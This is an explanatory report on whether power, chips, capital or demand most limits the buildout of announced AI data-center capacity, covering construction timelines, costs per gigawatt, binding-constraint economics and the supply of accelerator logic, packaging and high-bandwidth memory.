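# What most limits the delivery of announced AI data-center capacity: power, chips, capital or demand

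## How an announced data center becomes running compute

An AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings full of computers specialized for training and running AI models. Companies have announced far more of them than they have opened. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate program should exceed 9 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at its US sites by 2029. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, reports in *AI energy use* that only 0.3 GW of that was operating in April 2026. Announced US capacity grew by 101 GW between December 2025 and July 2026, according to *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) from the energy research firm BloombergNEF.

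People disagree about what holds back the rest of the announced capacity. Some blame the electric grid, and others blame a shortage of chips or of the memory inside them. Others point to electrical transformers, electricians, permits, cautious lenders, or doubt that AI will ever earn enough to pay for the data centers. To judge between these explanations, it helps to know which steps turn an announcement into working computers, and in what order.

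### What a gigawatt means

The industry sizes data centers by electric power. One gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A capacity figure may refer to *IT power*, which covers only the computing hardware, or *facility power*, which adds cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. A "one-gigawatt" site may therefore have room for a full gigawatt of servers or for little more than 0.7 gigawatts. Capacity is also a maximum, and average consumption is typically 60–80% of it. *AI Value Chain* (Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a note from the investment research firm Bernstein, estimates that a gigawatt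 of facility power supports 3,557 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Each rack holds 72 accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), for a total of about 256,000.

### Who takes part

In the simplest arrangement, a single *hyperscaler* (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta) finds the site, pays for it largely with its own cash and borrowing, fills it with servers, and uses the computing or rents it out. For example, Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, and the AI laboratory Anthropic uses it.

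Other projects split the roles among several companies. At Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe develops the campus, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI is the tenant. Laboratories are often tenants. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Often an *AI cloud company*, or neocloud, operates between the laboratory and the developer. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, are smaller firms that rent out accelerators and depend heavily on borrowed money. All of these companies also depend on chipmakers, lenders, and the local electric utility, which decides when the site may draw power from the grid.

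The split between hyperscalers and newcomers matters because newcomers account for most of the growth. BloombergNEF expects hyperscalers to hold 57 GW of US capacity in 2035 and other companies to hold 138 GW. Of the 100 largest US projects, 52 come from companies that have never built a data center. Among those from experienced developers, the median project is 8.7 times the size of the largest one its developer had delivered before.

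### From announcement to service

An announcement can come at almost any stage, from a developer with an option on farmland or a hyperscaler that has already poured concrete. The announced capacity is usually that of the finished campus, although large campuses open building by building over several years. Epoch AI points out that companies do not always publish the intermediate dates, and this alone makes announced capacity look nearer than it is.

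The developer secures land next, or often well before this point. The *Data Center Development Series* from Foley & Lardner, a law firm that handles such deals, starts with control of the site, then covers the tenant's lease, the power supply and the construction contracts. These steps can overlap. The buyer needs some approvals before completing the purchase, and Reed Smith, another law firm, advises that developers may need to pursue others alongside the purchase, depending on the schedule and how much risk they will accept.

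The power agreement is usually the slow part. The developer asks the utility for *interconnection*, which covers the studies, approvals and construction required before a site may draw power from the grid. Utilities used to handle these requests alone, whatever the customer's size. ESIG (2026), an association of grid specialists, argues that this no longer keeps the wider grid reliable and that regional bodies now need to share data and models. More parties are therefore joining the process just as customers want it to go faster. According to the *Large Loads FAQ* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, older large customers were mostly factories with long timelines that left room for study, whereas many data centers ask for a connection within months. In some US markets the wait exceeds four years, according to Building Design+Construction's *What really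 drives data center construction*. Power Magazine says approval after that long can amount to a refusal for a company whose chips will be out of date by then.

A developer can get around part of this wait by generating its own electricity. The plan for Abilene was to start on gas generators at the site and connect to the grid later. This approach also involves local governments, which rule on zoning, and air regulators, which rule on anything that burns fuel, including backup generators. Plans for one Anthropic–Amazon site list 238 backup generators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that diesel generators at gigawatt scale could reach the federal threshold for major air permits within a few hours of running.

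While engineers and lawyers work on power and permits, the developer looks for a tenant and financing, and it generally needs the tenant to get the financing. Lenders to a young company are in effect lending against the rent, so they care a great deal about what happens if the building is late, which varies by contract. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) describes a $44.6 billion contract between Nscale and Anthropic that may let Anthropic leave without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates. Under such terms, a late transformer or gas pipeline can become a financing problem. Hyperscalers can mostly skip this step because they can start building without a loan secured on a particular lease.

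Most of the time needed to develop a data center passes before construction begins, according to BloombergNEF's figures. Hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop a project, including 3 years of preconstruction. Other companies take 8.4 years, including 5.7 years of preconstruction. Construction takes nearly as long for hyperscalers as for other companies, at 2.3 and 2.7 years. Hyperscalers' advantage is in land, power, permits and money, and it mostly saves them time before construction.

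Construction can be quick. Typical build times are 12 to 18 months, according to the data firm Sightline Climate, as reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Building Design+Construction gives about 18 months from groundbreaking to power for a facility of only 50 megawatts. Much larger sites take longer, but not in proportion to their size. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to the first gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including some projected times. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was unusually fast, bringing a 140-megawatt data center into operation in 122 days with the help of gas turbines. These build times don't conflict with BloombergNEF's five to eight years, because Epoch counts from when the land is cleared and most of BloombergNEF's period comes before that.

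Once the roof is on, contractors install the switchgear, cables, pumps and chillers. The result is a *powered shell*, a finished building with electricity and cooling, ready for servers. Epoch AI allows 150 days by default from finished roof to first operation, including time to mount the racks and connect the network, and it pushes the date back if cooling or power equipment has not appeared by then. The work is more demanding than in an ordinary data center, where a rack commonly uses 10 kilowatts and fans can cool it. A Vera Rubin rack is rated for 220 kilowatts, and racks of this density need liquid running through metal plates on the chips.

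Data-center operators deliberately buy servers late in the sequence because idle servers lose value much faster than an empty building. Bryant cites Amazon managers as saying that the company typically buys them "a few months" before a data center enters service. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says the company spends cash 6 to 24 months before customers start paying, depending on the component. He puts the useful life of a data center at more than 30 years and that of chips and servers at five or six. At Bernstein's prices and a six-year life, a gigawatt's worth of idle racks loses about $450 million in value a month.

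*Energization* is when a site begins to receive power, from the utility or from its own generators. On a large campus this happens in steps, so one hall may be serving customers while the next is still under construction. After energization, the operator tests the machines, links them into a cluster and hands them over to the tenant. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the computing cluster comes online.

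Much of this work can overlap. The developer pursues land, power, permits, a tenant and a loan at the same time, each conditional on the others, and the utility can build its substation while the developer builds the halls and the chipmaker makes the chips. The last few steps cannot overlap much, since racks need electricity and cooling to run. A hall opens when the last of its inputs arrives, and those that arrived earlier go unused until then.

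### What it costs

Rasgon and colleagues put the price of a gigawatt of facility power at $47.3 billion in June 2026, assuming Vera Rubin hardware. Multiplying their rack-level prices by the number of racks gives this division:

| Part | Billion dollars per GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, without their memory | 14.1 | 30% |
| Memory and storage | 11.3 | 24% |
| Networking, other processors and the rest of the rack | 6.9 | 15% |
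| Electrical and cooling equipment for the building | 11.2 | 24% |
| Land and building | 3.8 | 8% |

Memory and storage now cost as much as the building's electrical and cooling plant. This cost estimate is also the least certain, because it assumes that the price of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor inside an accelerator, will roughly triple by 2027. At mid-2026 prices, a rack would cost about $8 million instead of $9.1 million.

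Electricity costs much less than depreciation. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which the analysts consider high, electricity for a gigawatt running all year costs $1.3 billion, against about $7.9 billion in annual depreciation. An operator that can afford the chips can afford to pay well over the usual rate for power, so a power shortage hurts it mainly through delay.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. That estimate counts a gigawatt of IT power, which supports more servers than a gigawatt of facility power, but it assumes Nvidia's previous, cheaper generation of chips and a grid connection with no power plant on site. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Young Liu, the chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, has also quoted $47 billion.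 His figure has the same 3,557 racks and the same power bill as Bernstein's, so it is probably the same estimate rather than an independent one. The choice of chip affects the total more than these differences do. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon’s Custom AI* reports that Morgan Stanley found a gigawatt built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs about twice as much as one built on Google's or Amazon's own, though the bank also credits Nvidia's chips with more computing per watt.

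### How much is running

Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 30 GW of AI data-center power at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch multiplied the number of AI chips sold by the five largest makers by the chips' maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The result is the power those chips would need if they all ran at full load at once, rather than measured use. Because the estimate counts chips sold, it includes any accelerators sitting in warehouses for lack of a building, which makes it hard to tell from the estimate whether chips or buildings are in short supply.

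Figures for 2026 are rougher. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives only "tens of gigawatts" for the middle of the year. Epoch AI's site-by-site database, which is based on evidence from the ground, listed 99 data centers in late November, with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, accounts for 1.2 GW of the IT power. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of the world's AI compute. If that share still held in November, and if the missing sites got as much computing from each watt, the world total would be around 46 GW of facility power. But coverage has probably risen since September, which would lower the total, and the missing sites probably run older, less efficient chips, which would raise it.

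Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm Gartner expects data centers to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31% of that. This works out to an average of 20 GW for AI servers, excluding cooling, which is roughly consistent with capacity that grew from 30 GW to somewhere in the forties and ran below its maximum.

The world may have added about 15 GW in a year, while the American pipeline alone grew by 101 GW in about seven months. The right response from a government or a company depends on the cause of that gap. If memory is short, a state that cuts a year from permitting will only get halls that stand empty until accelerators arrive. New chip factories will mostly produce chips that sit in storage if the shortage is in powered shells. Informed opinion in 2026 was divided. In June, Rasgon and colleagues found their industry contacts less worried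 about power than a year earlier, because ways of bypassing the grid seemed to be working. By October, Bryant was quoting Morgan Stanley analysts who saw more semiconductors being made "than there are places to put them."

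## What it means for a constraint to bind

Analysts who say that there are more chips than places to put them are making a claim about the *binding constraint*: the input whose small increase, with all others held fixed, would raise the amount of compute delivered. The idea is simplest when inputs are useless without one another, as those of a data center mostly are. Delivered compute is then the smallest of the amounts that the inputs allow:

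delivered compute = min(chips, powered sites, labor, money)

Each term is the capacity, in gigawatts, that one input could support if the others were plentiful. "Chips for 10 GW" means enough accelerators, memory and networking to fill 10 GW of data halls. "Money for 9 GW" means enough cash and credit to pay for 9 GW, or about $426 billion at Bernstein's price of $47.3 billion per gigawatt.

The *shadow price* of an input is the value gained from one more unit of it. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) gives an optimization problem in which raising a limit from 5 to 6 raises the best achievable result from 8 to 10, so the limit's shadow price is 2. An input that does not bind has a shadow price of zero, whatever its market price.

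*The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* argues that treating the shadow price as the most a buyer should pay for another unit, as people often do, can lead to wrong decisions, because the calculation has usually subtracted some of the unit's cost already. Suppose a finished gigawatt will earn its owner $60 billion in today's money, after running costs, and costs $47 billion to build, including $15 billion for the land, the building and its electrical and cooling equipment. The shadow price of a powered site is the remaining $13 billion, but the most the owner should pay for the site is $28 billion, because the calculation has already subtracted the usual $15 billion. An owner that has already bought the chips and has them in storage could sensibly pay even more, up to $60 billion minus whatever another buyer would pay for the chips.

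### An invented example

Suppose that next year the industry has chips for 10 GW, powered sites for 7 GW, money for 9 GW and more than enough labor. It will deliver 7 GW, leaving chips for 3 GW and money for 2 GW unused. The first row of the table shows what one more gigawatt of each input would add, and the other rows show how this changes as sites, and then money, become more plentiful.

| Chips | Sites | Money | Delivered | Gain from 1 GW more chips | Gain from 1 GW more sites | Gain from 1 GW more money |
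|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sites are the binding constraint until they reach 9 GW. Above that, money is the binding constraint, and any further sites stand empty. A government that acted on the first row by arranging 3 GW of new sites would therefore get only 2 GW of new compute. Lecture notes from UNAM, Mexico's national university, give the general rule that a shadow price correctly predicts the gain from a small change in an input, but a larger change can alter the situation.

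The row with 9 GW of both sites and money fits the definition awkwardly. Losing a gigawatt of either would reduce compute by a gigawatt, but compute would rise only if both increased. Optimization software labels a limit "binding" when it has no slack left, as in a spreadsheet report from the University of Pittsburgh, and by that convention both sites and money bind in this row. It is clearest to say that the two bind jointly.

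### Shortages, lead times, costs and delays

A binding constraint is easy to confuse with other problems, such as a *shortage*, which occurs when buyers want more of something at its current price than they can get. If buyers in the example wanted 15 GW of chips, perhaps for later years or to keep them from a rival, a supply of 10 GW would be a shortage. Chipmakers could truthfully report that they had sold out, but an extra shipment would go into storage instead of adding capacity.

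A long *lead time*, the wait between ordering something and having it ready for use, does not delay a developer that orders early enough. If switchgear takes three years to arrive and the grid connection takes four, getting the switchgear a year sooner would not open the data center any earlier. Lead times matter more for how long a constraint lasts once it binds.

The binding constraint may not be the most expensive input. Electricity costs much less than chips, but a data hall can't deliver any capacity until it has power. A price well above the cost of production is a sign that an input is scarce.

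A delay at a single project is limited evidence of an industry-wide constraint. If a late transformer holds up a data hall in Ohio and the owner sends the chips to a finished hall in Texas, total delivered capacity may not fall. An industry can also be tightly constrained while every project runs on schedule, because developers set their schedules with the constraint in mind.

### Tests from development economics

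Economists who advise poor countries have a similar problem, because many things are wrong at once and the government can fix only a few of them. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes ranking obstacles by how much growth would gain from relaxing each one, rather than by how bad each one looks. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from removing the tax if its businesses have little they want to invest in. Similarly, even the slowest permitting office in the United States does little to limit data-center capacity if nobody wants to build in its county.

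They mainly compared Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved and invested little. If a lack of savings was the obstacle, borrowing should have been expensive. It was in Brazil, where the overnight interest rate in 1998 was above 30% after inflation and the country paid about 12 percentage points extra on its foreign bonds. El Salvador had an investment-grade credit rating and some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and its banks were lending to businesses in neighboring countries. When Salvadorans abroad began sending much more money home, investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that Brazil was short of savings, while El Salvador was short of investments worth making.

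El Salvador's case matters for data centers because a low volume of construction loans could mean either cautious lenders or a lack of good projects. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign-aid agency that uses this method to choose what to fund, warns against the same mistake in its *Constraints Analysis*, noting that an input binds only where its supply is low and demand for it is strong. The formula above therefore needs another term for demand. If customers would pay for only 6 GW at prices that cover the cost, the industry has reason to build only 6 GW, and some of every other input will go unused.

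MCC takes four tests from a later practical guide, *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008). An input probably binds if its price is high, if output moves when its supply changes, if people go to great expense to get around the lack of it, and if those who need little of it do better than those who need a lot. The table lists the corresponding signs to look for in data centers. It also includes idle inputs, a sign that follows directly from the formula.

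| Test | If powered sites bind | If chips bind | If money binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High shadow price | Land with a grid connection sells for far more than similar land without one | Accelerators and memory sell far above production cost, and rents on old chips rise | Companies with sound projects pay very high interest |
| Output moves with supply | Newly energized halls fill with working servers within months | Extra chip shipments are soon running | New lending soon leads to new compute |
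| Bypass | Companies generate their own power or move to remote regions | Companies design their own chips or keep old ones longer | Companies borrow from suppliers or ask customers to pay in advance |
| Those who need less do better | Owners of spare sites or efficient chips gain ground | Companies with their own chips gain ground | Companies with plenty of cash gain ground |
| Idle inputs | Chips in storage | Powered halls without servers | Unsold chips and unleased halls, with willing customers who cannot get credit |

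The signs for labor are similar: heavy overtime, bonuses for electricians who travel, and factory-built modules that need less work on site.

All of these signs can mislead. Prices are good evidence of scarcity for things that trade freely, such as memory, but poor evidence for grid connections, because utilities charge regulated rates and make customers wait. A shortage of connections shows up instead in longer queues and higher prices for land that already has one. High prices can also come from market power, since a dominant chipmaker could charge far more than its chips cost to make even if it had enough for everyone.

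It is hard to tell whether output changes with one input unless the others stay constant, which they rarely do in a boom. Chips, sites and loans have all been growing together. The best evidence comes when an outside event, such as a new transmission line or a change in export rules, suddenly changes one input. The money sent home to El Salvador was roughly this kind of change.

When a company pays to bypass an obstacle, it shows that it expected the obstacle to cost it at least as much. The gas generators at Abilene and at xAI's first site are evidence of this kind that the grid was an obstacle. But a bypass that works also loosens the constraint. Widespread on-site generation would therefore be good evidence that grid connections had been holding companies back, but it would not show whether power was still holding them back.

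Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's example of comparing those who need much of an input with those who need little. Of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there. If money limited data centers, hyperscalers should be pulling ahead of AI cloud companies that depend on loans. But hyperscalers would probably pull ahead whatever the constraint was, since they also have advantages in land, power and permits. Comparing two AI cloud companies with similar credit, only one of which has a site with power, would tell us more.

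Rodrik also used the camels to warn that asking successful firms about their main problems may mislead, because those firms have coped. Hahn replied that a camel, if asked, would probably still mention water. He also suggested separating the constraints that slow existing firms from those that keep new ones out. This distinction matters for data centers because first-time builders account for about half of the largest US projects, and a Microsoft executive may be able to say little about what is stopping them.

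Idle inputs are the most direct sign of which constraint binds, but they are mainly useful for ruling constraints out. A company with chips in storage is not short of chips, though power, cooling, labor or permits could be holding it back. Some idleness is normal because racks take months to install and test. The absence of a stockpile does not show that chips are the constraint, because companies order servers late to keep them from sitting idle.

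### Why informed people disagree

People disagree about what limits data-center capacity partly because they are describing different companies. *The binding constraint on firms' growth in developing countries*, which uses World Bank surveys of firms from 2006 to 2010, finds that the main obstacles vary by country and by type of firm, especially by size. The same should be true of data centers. A hyperscaler with cash but no grid connection may be waiting for power while a nearby AI cloud company with a connection but no tenant is waiting for a loan, and neither can infer much about the industry from its own situation.

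Adding up inputs across regions causes a similar problem. If one region has chips for 5 GW and sites for 3 GW, and another has chips for 3 GW and sites for 5 GW, the national totals are 8 GW of each, but the country delivers only 6 GW. Owners may soon correct this by shipping chips, so it makes sense to count chips worldwide. National power figures, however, can hide a severe local shortage because substations can't be moved to where they are needed. National figures for money can also hide a mismatch between the companies that have cash and those that have sites.

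The answer also depends on how far ahead people are looking, so people who name different constraints may agree on all the facts. A site manager asked about next month may name a missing pump, because almost everything else is settled. Over two years, the same company can order more chips, but it probably cannot get a new grid connection in a market where the wait exceeds four years. Over a decade it can get both, and the main question is whether the compute will sell.

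The simple formula also leaves out that inputs can partly substitute for each other. If a new generation of chips does 1.5 times as much work per watt, the 7 GW of sites in the example could deliver 50% more compute without another substation, while more of the old chips would add nothing. A count in gigawatts would not show this improvement.

A company's choice of chip can be a clue to what it is short of. A company with plenty of money and little power has good reason to buy Nvidia's chips, which are more expensive but more power-efficient in Morgan Stanley's comparison. A company with plenty of power and little money may prefer cheaper chips that use more power. When companies can make such trades, several inputs can have a shadow price above zero at the same time. Asking which input would add the most compute for the same spending is then more useful than looking for a single limiting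 input.

The binding constraint is hardest to identify when companies have planned around it. Suppose everyone in the example learns early that sites will reach only 7 GW. Buyers cut their chip orders from 10 GW to 7, chipmakers use their factories for something else, and companies borrow for 7 GW instead of 9. When the year arrives, chips, sites and money all run out together, with no chips in storage or cash to spare. One more gigawatt of any single input would add no capacity.

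Finding the cause requires knowing which supplies could have grown at roughly their normal price when the companies placed their orders. If chipmakers would have filled a larger order but the utility could not have connected a larger site, sites were the constraint, even though chip deliveries now match site capacity. This is hard to establish afterward because no one placed the larger order.

Sometimes constraints bind together. A memory maker may not expand its factory until it is confident that the data centers will be built, and a utility may not build a substation until the customer shows that it has financing. Hausmann and colleagues allow for such interactions in their model, where the gain from relaxing one constraint is its own multiplier, λ, plus or minus the effects that pass through the remaining constraints. They consider those indirect effects nearly impossible to calculate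 in practice, so they advise relaxing the constraint with the largest λ first. That advice is less useful when inputs are exactly matched, because adding more of any one input then has no direct effect. Perhaps for related reasons, MCC typically ends its studies with two or three binding constraints rather than one.

### Whether every constraint is a lack of money

One could object that all these physical limits are financial. For a high enough price, a factory owner will give up a grid connection, electricians will move across the country, and a rival will sell its chips. A power shortage would then be just an unwillingness to pay enough for power.

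This is often true of a single company but much less true of the whole industry over a year or two, because many such purchases only move an input from one user to another. If OpenAI outbids Meta for a batch of high-bandwidth memory, OpenAI gets more compute and Meta gets less. The objection is more persuasive for power, since AI companies can buy out users in the rest of the economy and so increase the total available for AI. They can do less of this with high-bandwidth memory, because most of it already goes into AI chips.

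The necessary price may also be more than the compute is worth. In the earlier calculation, a site was worth at most $28 billion to a company that had not yet bought its chips. If the only available site costs $40 billion, the company will turn it down even if it has the cash, so it makes little sense to call this a lack of money. Finance binds when a company cannot raise funds for a project that would be profitable at an ordinary cost of capital. We can test for this by imagining that the company could borrow more on ordinary terms. Finance is binding, at least in part, if the extra money would lead to new compute, but not if it would mainly raise the price of the same number of gas turbines.

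Finance is nevertheless easy to blame. Drawing on more than a decade of such studies, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that a finance constraint is often harder to disprove than to prove, and that finance has often received more attention than it deserved. One likely reason is that other problems eventually lead lenders to refuse credit. If a bank turns down an AI cloud company because its site has no date for power, the underlying problem is power, but the company experiences a lack of credit. The World Bank survey data require the same caution, because they come from firms that may see only the refusal. In those data, access to finance is among the most binding constraints across all countries, and other obstacles appear to matter much less.

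Over ten years or more, the objection is mostly right. High prices fund new power plants, memory factories and apprenticeships, which ease the physical limits. The remaining limit is whether customers will pay enough for compute to cover those prices.

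## Accelerators, packaging and memory

The formula for delivered compute counts chips as one input, but an accelerator is itself assembled from parts that come from different factories. Logic dies do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies them with data. *Advanced packaging* is the manufacturing step that joins the two. An accelerator needs all three, so the chip term has a formula of its own:

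accelerators = min(logic, HBM, packaging)

### How an accelerator is made

TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the logic chips for the four largest designers of accelerators: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It prints the circuits on *wafers*, 12-inch discs of silicon that each provide dozens of usable dies. According to Epoch AI, 50–85% of dies typically pass testing at the most advanced generations, and larger dies fail more often. The leading accelerators of 2025 used the generations that TSMC calls 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer, as do many chips for phones, PCs and networks.

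High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, computers' working memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it by stacking eight or twelve DRAM dies on a base die and running connections vertically through the stack. Nvidia's H100 accelerator carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its later B300 carries 288.

TSMC then sets the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Nearly all high-end accelerators go through this TSMC process, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A failure at this stage is expensive because the working dies and memory already attached are scrapped. The version of CoWoS that most designers used through 2025 succeeds 95–99% of the time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips need a newer version, CoWoS-L, whose yields started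 lower but improved during 2025.

All this takes a few months, but adding capacity takes much longer. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator ships and begins packaging about eight weeks before.

### Why supply grows slowly

A new logic factory takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, an account of TSMC's April 2026 call with investors. Developing a new generation of chips, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years, TSMC's executives said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The supply of logic chips in 2026 therefore depends largely on the demand forecasts TSMC made in 2023 or 2024. TSMC can make some changes faster, for example by converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer work, as it is doing now, but this reduces its 5-nanometer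 capacity.

The supply of HBM is slow to expand partly because HBM needs so much silicon. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter report on a presentation by the market research firm TrendForce, says HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. The vertical connections take up room on each die, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a memory maker moves a tenth of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it loses 10% of its ordinary output and gains only about 3% as HBM. Making more HBM therefore reduces the supply of other memory unless the makers build new factories.

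Each generation of HBM also takes time to reach stable yields, and the customer must certify it for a particular accelerator. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that being certified by Nvidia now matters more than capacity. In June 2026 Nvidia certified all three makers for HBM4, the generation used in its Rubin accelerators, but early estimates gave SK Hynix 60–70% of the orders. Certification probably affects how orders are divided more than it contributes to the shortage, since every large maker was certified.

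Packaging has grown the fastest of the three. It needs less equipment than logic, and TSMC spends 10–20% of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, compared with 70–80% on advanced logic. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase.

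### Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the parts

Epoch AI, the most detailed public source on packaging and memory, concluded that they were the main limits on accelerator production in 2025. It found that the four largest accelerator designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output.

No company publishes these shares, so Epoch worked backward from sales. It estimated how many accelerators of each type the four designers sold in each quarter, mostly from their revenue, and moved each sale back to the time when the factories would have used the parts. It then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including some that US export rules had blocked. Finally, it converted chips into parts using the size of each design and the share of units that survive manufacturing. For packaging, the conversion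 is:

packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × share that pass)

Suppose a packaging wafer holds 15 accelerators and 95% of them work. A million working accelerators would then need about 70,000 wafers, roughly a month of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025.

Epoch compared the result with world supply, which it had to estimate differently for each part. The table uses figures from Epoch's quarterly dataset, which are slightly lower than its headline figures.

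| Part | Basis for the estimate of world supply | Four designers' share, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Four designers' spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue from these wafers, divided by estimated prices and scaled up to include other makers | 10% | 7% | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | Analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year | 87% | 59% | $8.3 billion |
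| HBM | Dollar sales, from memory makers' statements | 90% | 69% | $31.5 billion |

Some of these figures closely match other published estimates. For example, TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, and JP Morgan's estimate of Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 was within 3% of Epoch's. The quarterly numbers are less certain than the annual ones because a small error in timing can move many chips from one quarter to the next.

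In the quarterly data, the tightest constraint shifted from CoWoS packaging to HBM during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than they could use it, and their share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. They bought 64–68% of HBM during 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025, as Nvidia moved to chips with far more memory.

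HBM's share of accelerator component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, while logic's stayed near 13–14%. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

### What these shares can prove

A large share of a component's supply mainly shows that AI companies have few other buyers left to outbid. With 10% of advanced logic, they could double their supply by taking one in nine of the remaining wafers. With 90% of HBM, they could raise their supply by only a ninth, even if they took all the rest. This is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a "softer" constraint in 2024 and 2025. AI companies could get more logic mostly by bidding higher, whereas more HBM or packaging required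 new capacity.

But a large share doesn't show that a part has run out. Epoch measures HBM supply by sales, so the four designers could have bought 97% of it while some production lines stood idle. The main evidence that the lines were full is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Only the packaging figure compares use with capacity, and it can mislead because CoWoS has several versions. In mid-2025 there were reports of spare stock in an older version while CoWoS-L remained in short supply.

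Capacity for AI chips can be tight even when they use a small share of the total. In October 2025, when AI designers were using about a tenth of advanced logic and phone and PC makers were using the rest, TSMC's management told investors that both wafer and packaging capacity for AI were very tight, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. HBM's rising share of accelerator costs is also weak evidence of scarcity, since a B300 carries more than three times as much memory as an H100 and would cost more to equip even if memory prices stayed the same.

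A change in US export rules comes closer to testing whether HBM was a constraint. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that month. The share of HBM sales that Epoch could not trace to the four American designers reached 36% that quarter and fell to 15% in the next. The American designers soon bought nearly all the HBM that would have gone to China. If HBM had been plentiful, its makers should have had unsold stock for some time after losing that market. The rapid uptake is consistent with a shortage that had limited the designers' output, although Nvidia was switching to memory-heavy chips at the same time and would have bought more anyway.

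Accelerators can also use up scarce packaging and memory without delivering any compute. Nvidia wrote off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 unused H20 accelerators in 2025 after the United States restricted their sale to China, and it reportedly held another 700,000 unused H200s at the end of the year.

### The position in late 2026

Accounts of packaging supply in 2026 conflict. TechSoda cites TrendForce's projections that CoWoS capacity would reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to 10%. Yet in July C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He welcomed a rival packaging technology, Intel's EMIB-T, because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

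That remark implies that some customers could get logic wafers but not the packaging to go with them. In the same call, however, Wei described the gap between demand and supply for the most advanced logic as "very big," and he declined to say whether it was larger than the 30–50% that one analyst suggested. Wafers and packaging could both be in short supply if different customers lack different parts, or if supplies of the two are so closely matched that both limit production.

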